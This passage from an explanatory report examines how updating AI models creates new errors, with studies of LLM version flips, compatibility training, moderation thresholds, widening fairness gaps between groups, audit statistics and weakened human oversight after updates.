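Cacioli tested small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu used models with 7 to 9 billion. Larger commercial models might have been steadier. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) checked this with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, with the same settings. They counted a question as reliably changed if the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of questions at once.

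| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
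| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with Sol. In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions became reliably worse. Their permutation test is more informative than Cacioli's. For each question, they mixed all 100 answers from the two models, split them at random into two sets of 50 and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times and found no reliable changes at all in at least 95% of the trials, so the changes in the table are very unlikely to be sampling noise.

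The percentages probably overstate how often answers flip in everyday work. Xu and Wu deliberately chose sets of questions that the models got right only some of the time, because other questions can show little change. They rejected one popular set, MMLU-Pro, after only 2 of 30 sample questions met that condition. An organisation whose system is almost always right on its routine cases might see far fewer flips.

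Some of the decline also depends on what counts as correct. When Xu and Wu allowed for superficial differences in format, the drop in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to Sol shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. The update therefore did almost no harm for people reading the answers, but the format failures could completely stop a program that expects an exact format.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, extend the evidence to models from other developers. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answered a search query, keeping the instructions the same across versions, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With a simple set of instructions, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash had a flip rate of only 2.3%. At the other extreme, the move from GPT-4o Mini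 to GPT-5 Mini had a flip rate of 28.0%. Anyone checking the average would have noticed the GPT change, because exact agreement with the assessors fell by about 20 points.

Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they appear to be shares of all grades. In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, 6.7% of grades flipped from right to wrong and 21.8% from wrong to right. The difference, 15.1 points, lies between the accuracy gains on the two datasets (13 and 17 points), as it should if both rates are shares of all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini wrongly graded nearly half of the items that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

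More structured instructions did not reliably help. When Yu and colleagues made the models work through a list of questions before grading, the loss rate for GPT-5 Mini fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, but the rate for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash rose from 4.8% to 11.5%. To look for causes of the Gemini flips, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two versions' reasoning. With the simple instructions, it attributed 31% of the flips to the newer version giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the structured instructions, it classified 18% as sound reasoning contradicted by the final grade. These shares are rough, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the versions under study and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand.

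### Can a team predict which cases will flip?

If a team could identify the risky cases as they came in, it could send them to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign in six updates to open models, using two sets each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They examined signs from a single model, such as its confidence in its answer, and measures of how differently the two versions responded to the same input.

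No single sign worked in every case. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best guide. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often, although this varied between updates. Combining several signs seldom improved on the best single one.

The results also look better than they would in live use. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, so guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that information, which a live system does not have, the scores dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63.

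Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model, testing one update on each of three tasks. On school mathematics, this caught 27% of the flips, but overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points. On one set of programming problems, it caught 31% and accuracy did not change. On the other, it caught 29% and accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu had picked the warning signs after seeing the results, so the method might do worse in a real deployment.

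The return is poor because flips are hard to separate from repairs. In the example of 1,000 cases, sending a random 100 to the old version would prevent about 6 flips but undo about 10 repairs. A useful warning sign has to select the flips and leave out the repairs, but the versions disagree on both, so a sign based on disagreement will tend to select both. The team also has to keep paying for two models.

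### Training a new model to keep the old answers

Developers have more options than their customers because they can change how the model is trained. The most direct approach is distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. Some forms give extra weight to examples that the old model got right, so the new model copies fewer of its mistakes.

Ricci and colleagues combine distillation with margin preservation. While training an image classifier, they add a fixed bonus to the scores of all the new categories. If "cat" is an old category and "dog" a new one, the model can classify a cat correctly only if its cat score exceeds its dog score plus the bonus. They remove the bonus after training, but the extra distance between cats and dogs remains. However, the model learns the new categories less thoroughly because the bonus already raises their scores during training.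 To compensate, the researchers train it to imitate both the old model and a separate new one trained in the ordinary way.

A test of this used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The old model was trained to recognise 500 categories and the new one 1,000.

| Training method | Negative flip rate | Error rate on all 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 32.88% |
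| Distillation from the old model, matching raw scores | 7.55% | 34.70% |
| Distillation from an ensemble | 7.61% | 32.13% |
| Margin preservation, matching probabilities | 6.09% | 32.76% |
| Margin preservation, matching raw scores | 6.02% | 34.12% |

Plain distillation reduced the flips but raised the error rate by 1.8 points. Margin preservation removed about a third of the flips, and the version that matched probabilities did so with no loss of accuracy. The other version reduced flips by a further 0.07 points, but its error rate was clearly higher. Many flips remained with every method.

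An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs the developer averages. Averaging evens out the chance effects of any single training run, and the ensemble had the lowest error rate in the table. Running a whole ensemble for every request takes a lot of computing, so in this test the developer trains eight new models and then teaches one model to imitate all eight along with the old model.

Developers of language models can also train a compatibility adapter, an addition to the new model that brings its answers closer to the old model's. Cacioli cites earlier research in which such an adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%. The ImageNet results may not apply to language models, because writing a paragraph doesn't involve choosing from a fixed list of categories with clear margins between them.

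A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot use any of these methods. It can rewrite its instructions for the new version, add its own checks, or keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it.

### When new errors are a fair price

One reasonable objection is that many flips are noise and the rest are worth accepting for a better system. Xu and Wu's data partly support the first point. They drew one answer at random from each model for every question, as a quick test would, and found 175 flips from right to wrong across their nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable deteriorations. In 8 cases the question had become reliably easier for the new model, and in the rest the change was too small or too uncertain to count. But the quick test also missed more than half of the 202 questions that had reliably deteriorated, so noise hid real losses as well as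 producing false ones.

Whether the update is worthwhile despite the remaining flips depends on how much harm each error does. In the example of 1,000 cases, the update repairs 100 and breaks 60. If all errors are equally bad, it is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once a new error does more than 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, times as much harm as a repair does good. In Xu and Wu's results for GPT-5.4 to 5.5, the ratio of repairs to new errors is about 2.8 for mathematics, 1.6 for knowledge and 1.4 for following instructions. For Cacioli's Qwen pair it is 1.2, so new errors can be only slightly more serious than old ones before the update stops being worthwhile. These ratios are approximate, because a reliable change can be a shift from usually right to sometimes right.

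The reply is strongest for tasks like film recommendation, where the cases are much alike and a mistake does little harm. It is weaker when people have built procedures around answers that used to be dependable. If an office stopped checking a certain type of claim because the old version always got it right, a new error there will go through unchecked, while a fix on a type that staff still check saves them only a few minutes. The balance between fixes and new errors also changes if the errors fall on particular groups of people, or if they catch out users who had learned when to trust the system.

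Rolling back to the old version also causes errors, and in the example it would recover 60 cases but break 100. Yu and colleagues found the same imbalance with Llama, where upgrading from 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of grades and returning to 3 would lose 21.8%. If the new errors are concentrated in one kind of case, it may be better to handle that kind separately and keep the update for everything else.

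### Moving a threshold

A team can also create new errors without retraining anything. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example. The system answers multiple-choice questions about images, some with no correct answer among the options. A small classifier estimates whether each question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces its answer with "none of the above". Zhang tested three thresholds on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions, with the same model and classifier each time.

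| Threshold | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 54.63% |
| Strict limit on lost answers | 0 | 61.94% |
| Up to 0.5% lost in calibration | 8 | 74.05% |
| Classifier's default | 298 | 92.16% |

Each setting in the table catches more unanswerable questions than the one above it, but the last also discards hundreds of good answers. The best setting depends on whether a wrong guess or a needless refusal does more harm. As an alternative, Zhang retrained the model to decline. Its accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points, but it lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones.

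Meta made a similar trade-off on a much larger scale. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would adjust the automated filters on its social networks to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, which quotes the announcement, notes that Meta also relaxed some of its rules, including those on hate speech.

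A higher threshold is expected to reduce wrongful removals and leave more harmful posts up. Wrongful removals do seem to have fallen. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the amount of violating content stayed about the same in most categories. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75% on a weekly basis.

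There was some sign of the second part too. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. That is still very low, but it is an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Bullying and harassment also rose. Meta attributed the rise in violent content partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, so the company accepts that the change contributed. How much is unclear, because Meta changed several things at once and the published figures include no comparison group under the old rules.

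SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the fall in mistakes is partly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. A company can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 10% of the removals are wrong, it makes 100 mistakes. If it removes 500 at the same error rate, it makes 50, and can truthfully say that it has halved its mistakes. Engadget reports that Meta's removals fell overall. To tell how much of the fall in mistakes came from better judgement, a reader would need to know the share of removals that were wrong before and after January.

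The steady figures for violating content also no longer include posts that the new rules allow. Where Meta relaxed a rule, harmful content could have increased without affecting the figures.

Meta later began publishing the share of its removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts this share above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram worldwide. The share covers only what Meta removed, so it does not fall when Meta leaves more harmful posts up. In the same quarter, nudity and violent content became more common on both networks, and bullying became more common on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If better-trained reviewers recognised more violations, part of the increase may reflect more accurate counting.

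The improvement in wrongful removals did not continue on every measure either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as steady, except that the number of false positives more than doubled.

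## Can an update widen the gaps between groups of people?

An update's new errors may fall mostly on one group while the overall figures improve, as with the seasonal workers at the benefits office. To notice this, the office has to measure each group separately and compare the results. The difference between two groups in error rate or another performance measure is called the subgroup gap.

Auditors most often compare two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of real positives that the system picks out, and the false-positive rate is the share of real negatives that it picks out by mistake. For the sorter, a positive is a sound claim, so the true-positive rate is the share of sound claims that reach the fast track, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsound claims that do. The invented update below widens the gap between groups in both rates.

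| | Year-round employees | Seasonal workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, old version | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| True-positive rate, new version | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| False-positive rate, old version | 6% | 6% | 0 points |
| False-positive rate, new version | 5% | 9% | 4 points |

If 90% of claims come from year-round employees, both overall rates improve, with the true-positive rate rising from 69% to 78.2% and the false-positive rate falling from 6% to 5.4%. For seasonal workers, the office quickly approves slightly more claims, but it also pays more unsound ones, and the workers may have to return that money later.

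### Why the larger group has more influence

Developers usually train and test a model on the average over all cases, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a change lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point for a group that makes up 90% of cases and raises it by 5 points for the other 10%. The average error rate falls by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points, so the change looks like an improvement.

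The same thing can happen with recalibration, a mild update that adjusts predicted risks to match recent outcomes and normally doesn't change how people are ranked. In a hypothetical hospital, 91% of surgical patients are men, and a model predicts a 10% risk of complications for both sexes. The true risk has dropped to 8% for men but is still 10% for women. The average is now 8.18%, so a single correction lowers everyone's prediction to about that level. The error falls from 2 percentage points to 0.18 for men and rises from 0 to 1.82 for women.

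An update can avoid widening the gap between men and women. If the risks for both groups have moved in the same direction, one correction can help both. A model that uses sex as an input can also learn a separate pattern for women if the data include enough of them.

### Ten years of predictions about surgery

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations in the US veterans' health system to study this over a decade. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, develop pneumonia or return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged. A monitoring program recalibrated the other copy when its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual outcomes. Both the monitoring and the recalibration used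 the patient population as a whole, which is the usual practice.

About 91% of the patients were men. In 2013 the models were more accurate for women than for men, and that difference grew for all three outcomes when the models were not updated.

| Outcome | Starting accuracy gap, in women's favour | Recalibrations | Gap with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 9.6 points | 6 | Returned to near its starting size |
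| Death | 12.5 points | 2 | Grew less than without updating |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | 4 | No clear difference from the model left alone |

The paper is slightly inconsistent about pneumonia. Its results section reports no effect of updating on the accuracy gap between the sexes, but its discussion says updating reduced some of the gap's growth. The statistical test supports the results section.

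The results by race were less encouraging. In 2013 the pneumonia model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Accuracy then declined for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and the gap grew, so their small lead must have become a larger deficit. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, the racial gap stayed stable with or without updating.

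The models were more accurate for women than for men, but they missed a larger share of the women who became ill. Most patients have no complications, so accuracy mainly reflects how well a model avoids false alarms, and the models raised fewer of those about women. In 2013, the readmission model's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, was 13.8 points lower for women than for men. For pneumonia, the difference was 17.9 points.

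Updating also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity for patients as a whole. Sensitivity started at 69.4% and rose over the years in the copy that nobody updated. In the updated copy it fell below its starting level, although accuracy recovered. A likely reason is that readmissions became rarer, from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Recalibration lowers the predicted risks to match, so if the cut-off stays at 8.8%, fewer patients exceed it. That reduces false alarms and raises accuracy, but the model misses more of the patients who do return. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that never predicted a readmission would have been correct for roughly 91% of patients in 2013, compared with 68% for this model.

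Davis and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. They made many comparisons without a formal correction, and some groups were too small to study. They also applied the models to past records, so they could not observe what doctors would have done with the predictions. Still, the results show that a model left alone can become less fair and that updating it does not reliably restore fairness.

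### Why gaps move even if nobody touches the model

A gap between groups can change because an outcome becomes more common in one of them. Suppose a model flags 70% of the people in a group who will fall ill and 20% of those who will not. When 10% of the group falls ill, the model flags 25% of its members. If illness rises to 30% but the input data for sick and healthy people follow the same patterns as before, both error rates stay the same. The model now flags 35% of the group, and its accuracy falls from 79% to 77%. If another group also started at 25% and has not changed, the shares flagged in the two groups now differ by 10 points.

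*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that, under this kind of shift, some fairness measures stay fixed for an unchanged model while others can drift. An office that compares only true-positive and false-positive rates will therefore miss any new gap in approval rates. The proof relies on a strong assumption. In the surgical data, the false-positive rates also changed, so changing rates of illness cannot be the whole explanation there.

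*Fairness Drift* (2026) examines a valuation system over three deployments. The system's values stay fixed between updates, while market prices rise at different speeds. If it values homes in two districts at 200,000 and market prices reach 210,000 in one and 250,000 in the other, its valuations are 95% of the market price in the first district and 80% in the second. Anyone who knows the price movements can predict which way the gap will move.

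The timing of an update affects how useful it appears. If the market has already narrowed the gap, the new model has less to correct, and a comparison with the previous month will make it look less effective than it would have a year earlier. The new model can also go out of date quickly. If it values a district at today's price, that valuation will soon be too low if prices keep rising, or too high if they fall.

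### New data that only some people have

Hospitals sometimes add laboratory results to a risk model, although not every patient has been tested by the time the model makes its prediction. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update using 78,475 visits to a US emergency department. They trained two new versions of a model on the same recent records, one with the old inputs and one with laboratory results added. Three hours after arrival, each version estimated the patient's chance of admission to hospital, and the researchers put the 20% of visits with the highest estimates on an alert list. In a third arrangement, they kept the laboratory results but reserved for untested patients the share of the list they had under the old inputs.

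| Share of admitted patients on the list | Old inputs, retrained | Laboratory results added | Results added, places reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| With tests | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without tests | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Adding laboratory results helped overall, but it doubled the gap between tested and untested patients from 18.7 to 37.4 points. A typical test set included 889 admitted patients without tests. The retrained version put about 167 of them on the list, and the version with laboratory results put about 38 of them on it.

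The model had correctly learned that untested patients were at lower risk on average, because sicker patients were more likely to have had tests. But the new version was no better at identifying which untested patients were seriously ill, and untested patients lost places on the list to tested ones. When the researchers added only whether a patient had results, not the results themselves, the share of untested patients caught fell to 9.6%. Hiding whether a patient has results from the model is not a reliable fix, because in a smaller experiment on intensive care and death, the loss came from the laboratory values.

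Reserving places prevented nearly all the lost alerts with little downside. The pattern held at a second hospital, where adding laboratory results cut the share of untested patients caught from 22.6% to 4.9%, and reserving places brought it back to 22.4%. Even with the old inputs, the list at the first hospital caught only about as many untested patients as a random list of the same length would have. Doctors did not act on the lists in the experiment, so it measured lost alerts and not medical harm.

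Retraining can change some people's results more than others', even without new inputs. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Siddappa and colleagues cite Bilionis (2026) for the finding that repeated retraining changes predictions more for some social groups than for others, a difference that overall measures can miss.

There is also evidence that these gaps can stay stable after an update. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trained the early layers of a neural network to reduce differences between groups, then froze them and trained a new final layer for accuracy alone. On tables and text, the gap in true-positive rates changed by at most 0.51 points. On a set of face photographs it changed by up to 2 points, which is more serious because, in one task with those photographs, the original training had reduced the gap by only 2.23 points, from 7.65 to 5.42. The experiment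 replaced only the final layer, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a full retraining on new data.

### A smaller gap is not always an improvement

A gap between two groups also shrinks if service gets worse for the better-served group. Before the laboratory results were added, the list included 19.6% of the untested White patients who needed admission and 14.2% of the Black patients in the same position. Afterwards it included 4.7% and 3.9%. The racial gap fell from 5.4 percentage points to 0.8 because the model missed nearly all of these patients in both groups. With reserved places, the share for Black patients recovered to 11.7%, but the gap grew to at least 6.7 points. Someone comparing only the racial gaps would rate the second version the fairest of the three, although it was the most harmful.

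Something similar happened in the veterans' hospitals. The pneumonia model that nobody updated gradually became worse at estimating men's risk, while its estimates for women stayed stable, so the gap in calibration narrowed. Updating improved the estimates more for men than for women. Davis and colleagues think this is probably because men outnumbered women by about ten to one. The updated model was more accurate than the one left alone, but its calibration gap remained wider, so by this measure it was less fair.

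An update can improve one measure for a group and worsen another. Of the untested emergency patients, 22.7% needed admission. The version with the old inputs put their average risk at 33.9%, and the version with laboratory results put it at 26.7%. The version with laboratory results would therefore have done better on a calibration check, even though it dropped most of these patients from the list. The measure that matters depends on whether staff read the percentage to a patient, which requires good calibration, or work down the list, which makes a patient's place on it important.

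Whether an update widens or narrows a gap can depend on which population is measured. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared updated and unchanged models of employment on Census records from 29 US states. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points. When each record was weighted by the number of people it represented, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The false-positive rate for Black people rose in both calculations, by 0.56 points in the first and 1.06 in the second. An organisation that published only the unweighted gap could therefore claim progress while false positives for Black people became more common. Publishing each group's rates before and after the update would show that increase.

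### Why a measured reduction may be false

An audit relies on a sample, and small samples distort gaps in a particular way. Ceross and Zhu studied audits in which the updated model and the original "frozen" one judge the same people. For each period, the auditor calculates each model's gap *g*, which is one group's rate minus the other's. The effect of updating over *T* periods is then

*D* = (100 ÷ *T*) × Σ (|*g*<sub>updated</sub>| − |*g*<sub>frozen</sub>|).

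The vertical bars remove the sign, so only the size of the gap counts, and the factor of 100 converts the result to percentage points. A negative *D* means updating reduced the average gap. If the updated model has gaps of 6 and 8 points in two quarters and the frozen model has gaps of 9 and 7, *D* is (−3 + 1) ÷ 2 = −1 point.

Audits that report the size of a gap without its sign make a fair model look unfair when samples are small. Suppose a model treats two groups identically. By chance, half of all audits will find one group slightly ahead, perhaps by 3 points, and half will find the other group ahead by as much. The signed gaps correctly average zero, but their sizes average 3 points. The effect is weaker for a model with a large true gap, because chance seldom reverses the sign, and errors in the two directions mostly cancel.

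This matters most when one model has a gap near zero and the other doesn't. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups and the updated model has rates of 50% and 55%, so the true gap grows by 5 points. The average measured increase depends on the sample size.

| People in the smaller group | People in the larger group | Average measured gap, frozen | Average measured gap, updated | Average measured increase |
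|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | 3.05 |

Even in the largest sample, the audit underestimates the harm by about two points. Adding more periods of the same size does not correct this. With ten periods instead of one, the results vary about a third as much, but they cluster around 3.05 instead of the true value of 5. In 2,000 simulated audits of ten periods each, a common type of 95% interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. More than half of these audits still correctly concluded that the gap had increased, and none got the direction wrong.

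An audit can also get the direction of the change wrong. In another simulation, updating opened gaps of 5 points in seven periods and reduced a large gap by 5 points in the other three, so the true average was an increase of 2 points. With only 25 relevant people in the smaller group in each period, the audit subtracted too much for the frozen model in the seven periods when updating opened a gap. Between 0 and 143 of 2,000 audits wrongly reported a reduction, depending on how Ceross and Zhu calculated the interval.

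The counts in the table include only people with the outcome in question. A true-positive rate for deaths, for example, can be calculated only from patients who died. The veterans' data contain about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. About 1% of all patients died, and the rate was lower among women, so at most about 37 women died each quarter. A quarterly gap in true-positive rates based on so few deaths would be very unreliable. The accuracy gaps are more reliable because they are calculated from every operation.

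The choice of statistical method also affects the conclusion. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of true-positive rates across twenty histories of updates, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods. They counted a change as real if the whole 95% interval lay more than half a point from zero. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit's own records and recalculates *D* each time. A percentile interval covers the middle 95% of these results. A basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −4 to +1, the basic interval runs from −5 to 0.

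| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
| Intervals containing the true value | 92.20% | 84.55% |

Both methods used the same people and the same resamples, and their intervals were equally wide. The basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct answers but fourteen times as many wrong ones, including 13 reductions that had not occurred. Among the audits that reached a conclusion, 10.3% were wrong with the basic interval, compared with 3.7% with the other method. An organisation that tried both and published the clearer result would therefore often choose the less reliable one.

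The percentile interval isn't always the better choice. In the example with a true increase of 5 points and 500 people in the smaller group, the basic interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 12% for the percentile interval, and it detected the increase more often. Ceross and Zhu recommend choosing a method that suits the comparison and deciding what size of change matters before looking at the results. Their evidence comes mostly from simulations with simple models, and their calculations assume independent observations with reliable outcomes. The benefits office may have neither, since its own decisions affect which outcomes it learns. Most audits that used the percentile interval in their test were inconclusive, and an inconclusive result does not show that the gap stayed the same.

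### What an auditor can learn from limited samples

An outside auditor may have to assess a model whose owner is about to replace it. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) calculates how many cases the auditor needs to identify which replacements would leave a gap between groups unchanged. It focuses on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision. Statistical parity is easier to audit than a true-positive rate because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the real outcome.

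In this set-up, the auditor sees a sample of decisions but not the model that made them. The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A weak audit finds one of these models with nearly the same gap between groups as the current model, while a strong audit finds all of them, so the owner can switch to any one.

Weak auditing is possible when the list is limited, and precision is what costs most. For a finite list of *N* models, an allowed error of ε and a probability δ of failure, the sufficient number of cases grows in line with

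(18 ÷ ε²) × log(8*N* ÷ δ).

Taken at face value, this comes to about 86,000 cases for 1,000 possible models, an allowed error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure. Allowing an error of 10 points reduces the number to about 22,000. Considering ten times as many models increases it by only about a fifth.

Many kinds of model have endless possible settings, so the auditor cannot count them. Ajarra and Basu instead measure how many different patterns of treatment a kind of model can produce across the two groups. They call this the SP dimension. For example, a straight-line rule on two features can label three suitably placed people in eight ways, but Ajarra and Basu merge those that treat the groups the same, which leaves five. The auditor needs more cases as this dimension rises, and four times as many to halve the allowed error. If the model's flexibility is unlimited, no finite sample is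 enough for either kind of audit.

Strong auditing is harder because the auditor cannot check every candidate when there are infinitely many. Ajarra and Basu instead draw some at random and estimate what share of all candidates would preserve the gap. The owner can use this estimate to judge how much room it has to change the model, but the estimate does not guarantee that a candidate the auditor never drew would preserve the gap.

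The formulas describe worst cases, and small experiments suggest that ordinary audits may need far less data. Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest on two public datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of students. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimates of the gap were off by 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. These figures are hard to reconcile with Ajarra and Basu's claim that the error was consistently below 0.5 points for the candidate models, unless that claim refers to a different quantity.

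An update that passes such an audit could still harm one group, because statistical parity doesn't measure whether positive decisions went to the people who deserved them. Suppose the benefits office has 100 claims from each of two groups, with 50 sound claims in each, and sends 50 from each group to the fast track. This satisfies parity exactly. But if the sorter picks only the sound claims in one group and picks at random in the other, the true-positive rates are 100% and about 50%.

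## Do people still catch the system's errors after it changes?

An update to the sorter can weaken effective oversight, which is the ability of caseworkers at the benefits office to notice and correct the system's errors, even though their formal duty to check its work stays the same. An error that passes human review uncorrected is called an escaped error, and it reaches the claimant as a wrong decision.

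Caseworkers don't check every claim with equal care. After a few months, a caseworker might know from errors she found and cases that came back on appeal that the sorter is reliable for pensioners and unreliable for people with two part-time jobs. She therefore skims the first kind of claim and reads the second closely. But what she learned applies to the old version. If the new version handles two jobs well but makes mistakes about foreign pensions, she will keep reading the two-job claims closely and skim the pensioners' claims, where the new errors are.

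### How a more accurate model can lower the team's results

The best-known study of this problem is by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, who also published a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers seldom know what each user trusts, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that leaves individual users out:

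compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right.

This score is 100% minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it, so the earlier example of 1,000 cases scores 92.5%.

To see how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a game. In each round, an AI assistant called Marvin predicted whether an object was defective. Workers who accepted the prediction gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn the task, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

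Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and the researchers raised this to 85% after 75 of the 150 rounds. One group got a compatible update, meaning that the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, only small blue squares). This improved the team's results. In another group the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Until the workers in that group learned the new pattern of errors, they were worse off than if Marvin had never improved.

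The payoffs help explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the original Marvin fails earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. After the compatible update, she still earns 3.2 cents if she notices nothing, and 3.4 cents once she has learned the smaller set of errors. If the update is incompatible, and all the new errors fall on objects she used to trust, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents until she notices. The incompatible update therefore hurts workers who had learned the original errors, while a worker who blindly accepted every answer would gain from either update, going from 0 to 1 cent per object.

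A change to the system could disrupt real work more or less than it disrupted the game. Workers in the game learned the result after every object, which let them recover, whereas a caseworker may wait months for an appeal to show that a decision was wrong, or never find out. But Marvin's errors followed simple rules that workers could master. Real errors are messier, so caseworkers may have less precise knowledge to lose.

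Ordinary retraining does little to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was always better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The updates were extreme and the starting models were weak. At a score of 0.40, a new model can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time, and few organisations would keep such a model in use. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the scores. The first increases lowered performance only slightly, and later ones lowered it more.

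Later research suggests that users do not reliably adjust on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and adds that users tend to assume a new version is an improvement. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Kahr and colleagues showing that a system's accuracy and people's past experience with it both strongly affect how much they rely on it. The same review reports that people follow several distinct strategies, which an average describes poorly. After an update, some caseworkers may keep checking carefully while others stop, and the office's average would hide the difference.

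### When the better model still wins

After an update, a system can make fewer errors and people can still miss more of them, if they catch a smaller share. In an invented example, an update cuts a sorter's error rate from 10% to 4%, but the share of errors that caseworkers catch falls from 80% to 40%, so the rate of uncaught errors rises from 2% to 2.4%.

| Per 1,000 claims | Old version | New version |
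|---|---|---|
| System errors | 100 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 80 | 16 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 24 |

The escaped-error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. On a fast track of 20,000 claims a month, that is 480 wrong decisions instead of 400. If *e* is the system's error rate and *c* the share of errors that people catch, the new version lets fewer errors through when

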